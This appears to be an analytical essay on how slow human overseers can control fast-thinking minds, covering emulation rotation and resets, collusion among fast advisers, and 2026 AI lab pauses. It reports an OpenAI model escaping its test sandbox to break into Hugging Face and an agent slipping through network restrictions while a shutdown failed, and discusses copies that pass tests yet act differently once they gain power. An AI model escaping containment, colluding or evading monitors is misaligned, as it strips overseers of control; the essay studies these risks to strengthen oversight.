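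### Can slow overseers judge what they hear?

Members of Congress could at least understand what presidents told them. Rost argues that governance depends on this more than political theorists have noticed. Their theories assume what Rost calls cognitive comparability, meaning that those who govern and those they govern can think in roughly the same way and at roughly the same level. Rost tests this assumption by imagining a superintelligent AI with limited constitutional powers and judging it by six requirements drawn mostly from political theory. The last column of the table applies the same requirements to a team of human minds that differ from the public only in speed.

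| Requirement | What it demands | Rost's verdict on the AI | A team that is only faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Fails, and needs new theory | Citizens could follow the reasons, given time |
| Accountability | Overseers can see, question and penalize | Fails for now, but technical progress might help | Everything arrives late |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the agent or shut it down | Unsolved, but technical progress might help | Overseers can pause it if they control the hardware |
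| Non-domination | No one has unchecked power to interfere in others' lives | Fails, and needs new theory | Overseers can shrink the gap by slowing the team |
| Subsidiarity | The agent handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Fails, but better institutions might help | The same pressure to hand over more |
| Resilience | One failure does not bring down everything else | Fails, but better institutions might help | Several separate teams might help |

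Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together, as the separate parts of accountability do, because they all depend on people being able to judge the agent for themselves. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons they do not understand, and nobody can contest a bad decision unless they recognize it as bad.

One objection is that the test is rigged, since requirements drawn from democratic theory are bound to rule out an agent that no citizen can understand. Rost replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions. American courts, for instance, have used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Defendants could not see how it worked because its developer claimed trade secrecy, but it was a fairly simple statistical model. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools could remove, as distinct from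 incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even with full access.

Overseers could not readily follow a fast human team's reasoning, but they could understand it given time, and learning a result usually takes much less time than discovering it. Suppose an overseer needs one day to learn what would take a researcher *c* days to work out at normal speed. A researcher at speed ratio *k* then produces *k*/*c* days of learning for the overseer each calendar day, so the overseer can keep up only if *k* is no greater than *c*. If a year's research takes a week to learn, *c* is about 52. An overseer could then follow a researcher at *k* = 5 with about a tenth of their time. At *k* = 1,000, each day's work would take 19 days to learn. Extra overseers could share the work of learning if the research divided into separate parts, but not if each result depended on the one before.

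A gap becomes too large when overseers can no longer judge independently, though Rost gives no fixed threshold for this. A difference in speed can have that effect while the team is running. But overseers can pause a team of emulations and catch up, whereas pausing a superintelligent AI would not make its reasoning easier to understand. With check-ins, overseers lose that advantage because the team never waits for them.

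Overseers might also judge the team by its results. Rost discusses a theory by the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can check this from the authority's record without reconstructing its reasoning. That could work for a team that develops medicines, since people can see whether patients recover, but it would help little against a mistake that could happen only once.

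Two of Rost's warnings apply to speed almost unchanged. The first is that a capable agent's powers tend to grow. Legislatures may give it more tasks because it did well with the last ones, and in a crisis people may accept whatever works and approve it afterwards. A team that can do a year's thinking overnight would be very tempting to use in an emergency. The second concerns temporary power. Rost describes how the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator in 458 BC and he resigned after sixteen days, once the crisis was over. Such dictators could serve at most six months, and they lived in a community that expected them to step down. At *k* = 1,000, sixteen days would last 44 years for the team, and it would have spent most of that time with only its own members as a community.

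### Fast advisers for the overseers

Overseers could hire advisers who think as fast as the team. A single adviser at *k* = 1,000 could replace the 1,000 slow overseers that a team of ten at that speed would otherwise need. An overseer could also ask the adviser a question in the evening and have an answer the next morning that had taken more than a year of thought.

Legislatures already rely on staff in a similar way, though not always enough. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* describes political scientist Elaine Kamarck's proposal for a professional office that would monitor federal agencies constantly instead of waiting for complaints. Kamarck proposed the office after documenting the decline of Congress's own research service.

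Fast advisers would relieve the backlog, but the overseers would still decide at normal speed and would have a second group of fast minds to worry about. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long-running disagreement about delegation to experts. Some scholars assume that experts will use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to giving up control, while others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. The same disagreement applies to an adviser at *k* = 1,000, who lives through 83 years between monthly meetings and may have more in common with the team than with the public.

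Overseers could check the advisers by picking verdicts at random and slowly redoing the work behind them. This would discourage habitual dishonesty much better than a single betrayal. If overseers rechecked 20 verdicts a month, they would have an 88% chance each month of catching an adviser who falsified one in ten. But an adviser who issued 1,000 honest verdicts and then lied about the one that mattered would almost certainly go undetected.

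A second adviser would help with that. Two parties that distrust each other, such as rival governments, could each choose one, and the overseers could concentrate on where the advisers disagreed. The advisers would have to work separately, without private conversations with each other or with the team, because otherwise they would have decades in which to collude. Overseers could also replace the advisers with fresh copies after short periods, but would then lose what the advisers had learned.

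It would also make sense to limit the advisers' power. They could pause the team at once, but only the slow overseers could let it start again. A disloyal or mistaken adviser could then waste time but could not approve anything dangerous, although one who kept quiet about a danger would still do harm. False alarms would hurt the team in a close race, since a week's pause would cut its lead by a week.

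Overseers of AI-aided teams already have a weak form of fast adviser, because they can use AI to review code and documents. But they may get these tools from the company they are supposed to check, and an AI model used to review its own developer's work could have the same blind spots as the model that helped produce it. A public body could reduce this risk by using models from several developers and planting faults to see which ones each model misses.

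### Emulations that supervise one another

In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of machines that surpass human intelligence, Nick Bostrom considers a group that would supervise its own enhancement. The group would start with emulations of people whose values seem acceptable. Making them more intelligent might corrupt those values, so the group would proceed in small steps. It would first enhance a few copies while the others studied how they behaved. If the enhanced copies seemed sound, more of the group would receive the same enhancement and could then help judge the next one.

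At each step, the judges are only slightly less capable than the minds they examine, so Rost's cognitive comparability holds between neighboring generations even if the last is far more capable than the first. Rost also suggests that several agents checking one another could be safer than a single powerful one. Emulations would be easier to examine than ordinary people, since an operator could run the same copy through a test many times and compare its choices with those of its unenhanced original.

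Small errors can still add up. If each step had a 2% chance of changing the group's values in a way the judges missed, the group would have about a 67% chance of getting through 20 steps without such a change. Taking fewer steps would leave fewer chances for error, but at each step the judges would have to assess a mind further from their own. Copies of one person might also all miss the same fault, so a group drawn from many different people would probably be safer.

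The same approach could raise speed instead of intelligence. Ten doublings lead from normal speed to *k* = 1,024, and each group could supervise one that ran twice as fast. For every month a supervising group lived through, the group above it would do only two months' work. But there would be nine groups between the fastest team and the public. If each noticed or passed on a real warning 95% of the time, only about 63% of warnings would reach the public. Letting every group pause the one above it, without waiting for permission from below, would avoid most of this loss and nearly all the delay.

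Somebody still has to keep the supervisors loyal. Bostrom's arrangement relies mainly on each generation's judgement of the next, so a fault that spread through the whole group could leave nobody inside to report it. The public could keep paused copies of the original members and wake them to examine their successors. These copies would still have the values the public had approved, because they would have been paused the whole time, but they would also know less than anyone else in the group about the work they had to judge.

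## Would returning members to normal speed keep their values close to the public's?

A paused emulation keeps the values the public approved, but only because it does no work. The members who do the research live through years of it, and their values may drift, so overseers would need a way to correct this. In rotation, a member returns to normal speed, lives among ordinary people for a while, and may then rejoin the team. The member keeps what they learned, but also keeps any drift that life at home doesn't reverse. In a reset, the operator replaces the member with an earlier saved copy, which removes both the drift and the learning.

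Rotation and resetting apply mainly to emulations. Nobody could reset enhanced humans, and they could rotate back to normal speed only if they could switch the enhancement off. People aided by AI already return to life among the public every evening.

### Would a copy stay loyal to its original?

The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts with a simpler case, one person and a faster emulation of that person. Its author expects the two to get along, because both would want to protect the same family and solve the same problems. The author claims that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, unless someone ran it 10,000 times faster than everything else until it went insane. A stronger claim is that an emulation could act almost exactly as its original wanted before the upload, which the author thinks is roughly true of some people but not all.

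Even then, the author doubts that such close agreement would last. The copy would have to keep studying its original just to understand what the original wanted, and its loyalty would probably still weaken into general goodwill. At *k* = 1,000, the copy would have little to study, because the original would live through less than nine hours in the copy's year and might sleep through most of them. The copy's knowledge of its original would stay fairly current, but the copy could stop caring about the same things.

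One commenter objected that their own values had changed in ten years, so a much faster copy would soon diverge. The author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so this need not be bad. The commenter thought about 70% of that endorsement was circular, because people judge their new values by those same values. They attributed another 20% to people justifying their decisions afterwards, and only 10% to changes the earlier self would have approved. They could imagine being horrified by a version of themselves after centuries of drift. The author answered that values are much more stable in adulthood, and that their own past self would approve of who they are now.

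With emulations, overseers could test this by waking a saved earlier copy and asking whether it approved of how its successor had changed. The successor would have to stay out of the conversation, since it would know better than anyone how to persuade its former self. The copy's approval also wouldn't be enough for a team that acts for the public, because the public might dislike a change that both versions welcomed.

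### What a month at home would cost

Suppose every member of a team at *k* = 1,000 goes home for a month at normal speed after each subjective decade. The decade takes less than four calendar days, so the team spends 89% of its calendar time at home. Its effective speed falls to about 107, and an equally fast rival that never stops would erase a three-month lead in about 3.4 months. Yet the month at home is less than 1% of the time each member lives through.

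| Subjective time away | Time at home | Effective speed at *k* = 5 | Effective speed at *k* = 1,000 | Share of lived time at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 month | 4.8 | 107 | 0.8% |
| 3 years | 4 weeks | 4.4 | 38 | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 1 month | 3.5 | 12 | 7.7% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 3.3 | 9.9 | 9.1% |

Sharing the public's experience takes calendar time, which a fast team is trying to save. If members spent half their lived time at home at normal speed, their effective speed would be below 1 however fast the hardware was, so they would get through no more research than people who had never sped up.

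Nobody knows how quickly drift reverses, so it is unclear whether a month at home could undo a decade away. Suppose each decade away adds the same amount of drift, and a year at home undoes half of the accumulated drift. A month at home would then undo less than 6%. After 12 rounds of a decade away and a month at home, which would take a little over 13 calendar months, a member would still have more than eight decades' worth of drift. A full year at home after each decade would bring the drift below one decade's worth every time, but would cut the team's effective speed to about 10 times normal. A month might be enough to correct shallow drift, such as unfamiliar manners or ignorance of the news, but it seems much too short to change what someone has come to care about over ten years.

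A team could avoid most of the delay by sending its members home in turns. To keep ten posts filled under the schedule of a decade away and a month at home, it would need about 94 members, with roughly 84 at home at any time. If the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, as Hanson expects, running all 84 would cost less than a tenth as much as running one member at work.

But while a member was at home for a month, the others would do 83 years of research. If a year's research takes a week to learn, as in the earlier example, the member would need about 19 months to catch up with the work done in one post. The operator might prefer to keep a copy of an experienced member working while that member went home. A rotation rule would therefore have to cover copies too, or the team could comply without interrupting anyone's work.

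### Replacing a member with a saved copy

Shulman describes how an operator could use resets to keep a workforce loyal. Every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so the operator could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and examine their software directly. Once the operator found a saved version it trusted, it would use copies of that version for short periods, delete each before its values changed much, and start another from the same state. Shulman suggests that even governments that distrust each other could share inspection teams of such copies.

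The arrangement suits short tasks best, because each new copy has to learn about the project from the beginning. Suppose one copy at a time works on a theory, each copy lives for a subjective year, and a year's research takes a week to learn. Once the project contains 26 years' worth of results, each copy spends half its life reading. A project at *k* = 1,000 would reach that point in about 13 calendar days. It could never get beyond 52 years' worth of results, because a new copy would then spend its whole life catching up. Giving each copy ten years would raise the limit to 520, but would also give its values ten times as long to drift.

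For longer jobs, Shulman suggests saving a new version of an emulation once it has learned what it needs, then using copies of that version for short parts of the work. This would avoid much of the relearning. But the emulation might have drifted while learning, so the operator would have to test the new version before relying on it.

### How far Hanson's objections hold

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He mainly disputed the prediction that groups of self-sacrificing copies would dominate the world, but several of his objections also apply to a small research team.

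An organization loses innovation if it allows only short-lived copies of a single master version. Copies adapt differently to different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. This is a serious problem for research, where people never write down much of what they learn, such as which approaches feel promising. An operator could save and test a separate version for each specialty, though each would soon fall behind the project. The loss would matter much less for routine work, such as checking code against a fixed list of faults.

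Hanson also doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. He thinks Shulman pictures them as something like a small file that every copy could share. Resets do not require separating values, because they restore the whole mind. But if Hanson is right, an operator could not use the ideal remedy for drift, which would be to restore a researcher's original values while keeping their ten years of knowledge. The objection holds for now because the way a brain changes with experience is the least understood part of emulation.

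His warning that detecting changes in values might take a lot of resources applies more to rotation than to resets. Before a member went back to the team, somebody would have to judge whether their time at home had brought their values back toward the public's. With resets, the operator deletes each copy without needing to know whether it has changed. But resets depend entirely on the original tests, and every copy would have any fault those tests missed. A copy might behave well in every staged situation, then act differently when it discovered something that gave it real power.

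Hanson also argues that evolution and culture have already adapted people to loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is speculative, and it applies to altering people rather than choosing trustworthy ones. But he observes that organizations share values more successfully on a small scale than on a large one, which favors a research team. He accepts that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would agree more easily, though even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

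Hanson would rely more on contracts. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including what it would start with and when it would end. A member of a fast team might agree that each copy would stop after a year. The contract would set clear expectations, but a copy that had changed might no longer want to honor it, so overseers would still need to control the hardware.

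### Who would agree to be replaced?

A copy that has worked for a year has memories and friendships that no other copy shares. If emulations are conscious, deleting the copy looks a lot like killing someone. Shulman answers that some people would not see it that way. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, rather than being the same individual. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward saying that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

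That machine preserves all a person's memories, whereas a reset loses everything since the last save. Shulman notes that some might consider a reset no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. The comparison seems reasonable for a copy that has lived for one day, but much less so for one that has lived for ten years. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might, knowing that another copy would continue their life and commitments.

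Shulman therefore expects operators to choose people partly for their values and their views on identity, which would make the team less representative. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* raised a similar problem with choosing uploads for their skill at philosophy, saying that atheists would be heavily overrepresented and many people would object that the candidates did not share their views. A public that fears death might be just as uneasy about a team whose members were chosen because they do not mind death.

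The person also consents before being copied, while the copies bear the consequences. One reader of *Shulman On Superorgs* thought the arrangement would control individuals more tightly than most dictatorships do, and found it remarkable that the discussion hardly mentioned slavery. Another commenter, replying to the essay on uploading, feared that people would mistreat emulations undetected on private servers. Governments might not protect emulations that had no power to rise up. The essay's author thought surveillance might be easier in a society of emulations, but accepted that preventing abuse would be a serious challenge. Resets would make prevention harder still, because they erase victims' memories of the abuse.

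An operator could meet part of the objection by letting old copies retire and live at normal speed instead of deleting them. The public would also gain witnesses who remembered what the team had done. But a team of ten at *k* = 1,000 with one-year working lives would produce about 10,000 retired copies every calendar year, and running them would take as much hardware as the team. Suspending them would take much less, though a copy might see little difference between being deleted and being suspended with no plan to wake it.

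### Rotation and bribery

Human organizations have tried rotation for several reasons, and the best experimental evidence concerns bribery. In 1998 the German federal government decided to rotate staff in sensitive posts regularly. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in Bonn with participants, mostly students, who each played a firm or an official for 30 rounds. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

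In each round, a firm could offer an official up to nine talers, the experiment's currency, and the amount tripled if the official accepted. The official then chose between two decisions. One gave each player 36 talers. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three talers from each of the 16 other participants. An accepted bribe had a 0.3% chance of being discovered, in which case both players would lose their earnings. In the version with rotation, 54 participants changed partners at random every round. Abbink compared them with 18 pairs who had stayed together throughout an earlier experiment.

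Rotation cut the average bribe offer by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. Officials chose the harmful decision in 14% of rounds instead of 43%. They were about as likely as before to accept a bribe, but less likely to do what the firm wanted in return. Firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round, so both sides had less reason to cooperate.

*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* likewise found that officials in both countries returned favors less often when they dealt with strangers. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), where officials had committed themselves to returning favors, rotation reduced how often they accepted bribes and how often they made harmful decisions, but not the share of firms offering bribes.

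Abbink's participants played for less than an hour, which is hardly long enough for anyone's values to change. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that rotation would bring members' values closer to the public's. Rotation worked by removing the prospect of future favors. On a fast team, changing who works with whom might similarly stop members from helping each other hide a breach, but it would have to happen during a stint, since people who spend a decade together have time to build trust.

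### Auditors and their clients

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, but the companies' managers have a say in hiring them. To keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients, American rules require audit firms to replace the partner in charge of an audit every five years. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz examined American audits between 2008 and 2014. According to CPA Practice Advisor, their sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. After a change, hours rose and fees fell. Audit firms often had the next partner shadow the old one, and changes were more disruptive when several team members were new at once.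 CFO Dive reports that a separate study also found no improvement in the first year or two after a new partner took over.

From 2006 to 2012, Italian rules required the audit partner to change after six years and the whole audit firm after nine. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio studied audits from those years in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (2020). A change of partner was associated with a 26% to 36% fall in their measures of questionable accounting, such as unusual adjustments to earnings. Changing the firm brought no further improvement. Changing firms may not help, or partners may already work more carefully to avoid embarrassment when a different firm eventually examines the accounts. Horton and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, because Italy had no period in which only partners rotated.

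These studies measure audit quality, which depends on expertise and effort as well as loyalty. *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* (Bamber and Iyer, 2007) points out that auditors need familiarity with a client to understand it, but that this familiarity also threatens their independence. A fast team could copy the useful parts of the system by having successors shadow members before they leave and then examine their work, neither of which would require changing anyone's values.

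Bauer's experiments in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* come closer to testing loyalty itself. Experienced auditors judged an ambiguous case involving a client. Those who identified more strongly with the client agreed with it more, but only when Bauer had not reminded them of their professional identity. A second experiment, with a clearer case, was inconclusive. Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden and found that they were less objective when a client's managers led in an inspiring way, partly because the auditors came to identify with the client.

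Bauer's auditors had no previous relationship with the client, so loyalty can shift quickly. *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, the published version, therefore questions whether rotation is the right remedy. A month at home might restore a fast team member's sense of belonging to the public sooner than the decade away would suggest, but that feeling could fade just as quickly once they went back to the team. Regular reminders of whom the team works for would take very little time, though an effect on one judgement in an experiment may not last through ten years of isolation.

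### Diplomats on home leave

American diplomats have the closest human equivalent of rotation, because the stated purpose of their home leave is to keep them in touch with the country they represent. The U.S. Department of State's *Home Leave* (2000), part of its staff manual, calls this "reorientation and re-exposure". The leave is normally 30 working days, with a minimum of 20, and most people who take it must return to service afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Home leave; leave for Chiefs of Missions; leave for crews of vessels* lets diplomats earn up to one week for every four months abroad. At that rate, a subjective decade away would earn 30 weeks at home, and a team at *k* = 1,000 would have an effective speed of 17.

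The U.S. Code also allows the government to order home leave after 12 months abroad, and requires it to do so as soon as possible after three years. But the manual allows shorter visits when the diplomatic service needs them, and since 2021, diplomats posted without their families can take the leave where their families live, even outside the United States. Leave taken abroad is kinder to the families but does not reacquaint the diplomat with American life.

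According to a 2010 column in The Foreign Service Journal by an officer of the diplomats' association, members' schedules rarely allowed more than the minimum home leave, and some people spent part of it on medical treatment they had put off. Many went through their careers with large numbers of unused days. Those with big families or small incomes complained about hotel and car rental bills, since few had a home in the United States to return to. The association wanted the department to allow shorter visits so that people could stay in closer touch.

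None of this measures whether home leave changes diplomats' loyalties, and the manual has no test of whether someone has been reoriented. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (1971) complained that diplomats took pride in their separateness and that the president did not always trust them. Home leave is also easier for a diplomat than rotation would be for a member of a fast team. A diplomat who returns after three years abroad finds friends who are three years older and have followed much of the same news, whereas a member who returned after a subjective decade at *k* = 1,000 would find friends who had lived through less than four days.

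### The members who return least

While one member is at home, the others gain experience. Suppose a team lets one indispensable member skip the month at home. At *k* = 1,000, that member does 1,000 years of work in a calendar year, while colleagues who follow the rule do about 107 each. The exempt member would know far more about the project than anyone else, and the others would turn to that member for decisions. At *k* = 5, the exempt member would have little advantage, doing 5 years of work to the others' 4.8.

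Rotating members of a fast team could give the most influence to the people furthest from the public. The team would also want to make exceptions for its most valuable members, as the State Department does when the service needs someone. Members who enjoyed being at home might not return, leaving the team to those who preferred its company. Overseers could find that everyone who rotated had values close to the public's, while the people making the decisions had not been home for centuries.

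Resets avoid this because every copy has the same short life. But the operator still chooses which saved version to use, and might pick the most productive one rather than the one most loyal to the public. Overseers would have to control that choice and keep it separate from the team's results.

A rotation rule could give authority over important decisions only to members who had recently lived at normal speed, without exception. An expert who stayed at high speed could still advise them. But those members would have missed decades of work and might depend on the expert to explain it, so the rule would not fully control who has influence.

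## What have attempts to slow AI research shown?

Nobody has yet sent an emulation home or replaced one with a saved copy, but in 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, tried to slow research that their own models were speeding up. The companies' staff are the AI-aided teams described earlier, while the boards, evaluators and governments that oversee them still work at ordinary speed.

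By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. To test the harder skill of deciding what to try next, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, preferred the newest model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Human judgement still mattered a good deal that spring, but AI was carrying out people's decisions much faster.

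### A promise to stop alone

Anthropic used to promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). No regulator or court could enforce the original promise.

That June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that stopping alone had limited value. One company could pause immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front, and it would not start the wider public deliberation that Anthropic thought was missing. Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers whose models were among the most capable verifiably did the same.

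Anthropic's promise resembles the conditional pledge in Han and colleagues' model, except that developers in the model know who has accepted the pledge and who has cheated. Anthropic acknowledged that real developers don't. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, check on one another, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that carried on secretly could take the lead. Anthropic's condition can't be met until there is a way to verify a pause, so until then the promise doesn't require the company to do anything.

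In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) agrees with Anthropic's warning but thinks the company understated the obstacles. Anthropic's discussion never mentions China, and Goldstein argues that nobody could enforce a pause without controlling the supply of chips.

Anthropic has kept a less demanding promise. In May it promised to publish more about how AI was speeding up its own work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and it released the June figures within weeks. The company gave up very little of its lead by publishing them, especially since it could choose what to leave out.

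### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing its hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers took about a week to discover this, according to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The company had tools that could have detected the escape, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said staff had not used them in this test because they underestimated the model.

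On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had set that level in advance, and its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches it, even if the company has no plans to release the model. The pause is some evidence that a threshold written down beforehand can affect what a company does. But it came after an embarrassing accident, so it is hard to know whether the threshold alone would have been enough.

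OpenAI paused training for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some of the work had restarted by the time the pause was announced, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

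OpenAI also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that the monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the company had no chips to spare, it could do about a sixth less of that work. Over twelve weeks, it would lose as much work as in another two-week pause, so the monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did.

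Some readers of the announcement asked what evidence outsiders would see that the models were now safe enough. Others suspected marketing, or wondered whether companies would start to blame safety when a training run was going badly. 刘 notes that the pause came at a commercially awkward time. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, which disappointed some investors, and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. This timing makes it somewhat less likely that the pause was purely for publicity, but a struggling company might also want a respectable explanation for a late model.

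The second pause began after an incident on September 20. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system again. Training restarted on October 1, after 11 days, in environments with no internet connection, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

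This was closer to a synchronization point than the August pause was, because OpenAI publicly stated what had to happen before work could continue. But OpenAI also set the conditions and decided that it had met them, which made it both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms.

### Faster ways to stop

A week after the September incident, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that AI companies cannot yet meet that standard. Its own safety case for the September run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and reviewers who accepted that assumption would have approved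 the run.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system with three stages. During research, staff keep a model in a closed environment. They test whether it behaves as intended before more employees can use it, and monitor it closely afterwards. Release to the public requires further protection against misuse. The company must review a model before it moves to the next stage, so the process includes compulsory stops.

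OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its research models. According to the company's *Control Room*, the system connects all the computing jobs in which those models produce output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system itself fails, much as a licensed chip stops when its permission runs out. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that in September, by contrast, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

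Between July and November, OpenAI went from taking a week to notice a problem to having a system that could stop one in under a minute. Most of the remaining delay would come from people at OpenAI deciding what to do. Under the company's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. This arrangement doesn't let anyone outside the company use the system to stop a problem.

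### Amodei's two essays

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei thinks every company should treat as its own failure. He argues that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved just as badly could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

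Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models misbehave in ways that people can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for safety research. He proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, then try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

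Parekh (2026), in the newsletter commentary *AI*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the idea within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists the steps Anthropic was taking by itself. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies must slow down enough to handle the most dangerous period safely. Anthropic had delayed training its next model and would wait two weeks before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could filter out misuse more reliably. Parekh notes that Amodei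 calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

A pause in releases differs from the other attempts because a company that withholds a model can still use it for research. Anthropic's staff were using its Mythos Preview model internally in the spring, while the company was withholding it from general release. Such a pause protects the public from misuse, but it can also widen the gap between the company and the public by giving the company's researchers faster tools that nobody else has.

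### What six weeks amounted to

The delay affects pretraining, the stage in which a new model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it wanted better security for the finished model and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei says no actual or suspected incident caused the delay, and that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

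The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a very different figure. Its researchers use a computer model of how AI gradually takes over and speeds up AI research to estimate how long a particular restriction would delay given capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true postponement is slightly longer.

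The figure is so low because Anthropic continued its other research. Its staff could still run experiments, improve their software and work with the models they already had. If the estimate is right, the delay slowed progress toward dangerous capabilities by about 5% to 7% while it lasted. Losing two or three days would use up about 3% of a three-month lead over a rival, compared with about half for six weeks of complete inactivity.

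Both figures could be correct, because Amodei measures how late one model will be, while Lifland measures how late dangerous abilities will arrive. A model that starts training six weeks late may well bring in six weeks' less revenue. For a public that needs time to understand and respond, Lifland's measure matters more. But it leaves out the value of better security, which could prevent a theft whether or not the delay slowed anything. Lifland's estimate also comes from modeling events that have never happened, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

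Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. In the discussion under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its chips to the next stage of work on them. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake delay because it would be so damaging if it came out. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although share prices can move for many reasons.

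### A speed limit between generations

Amodei's most original proposal for law concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Companies have done this in small ways for years, for instance by having models write code that filters data. At the extreme, an AI system would build its successor without human help or understanding, and that successor would build another. Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should allow it.

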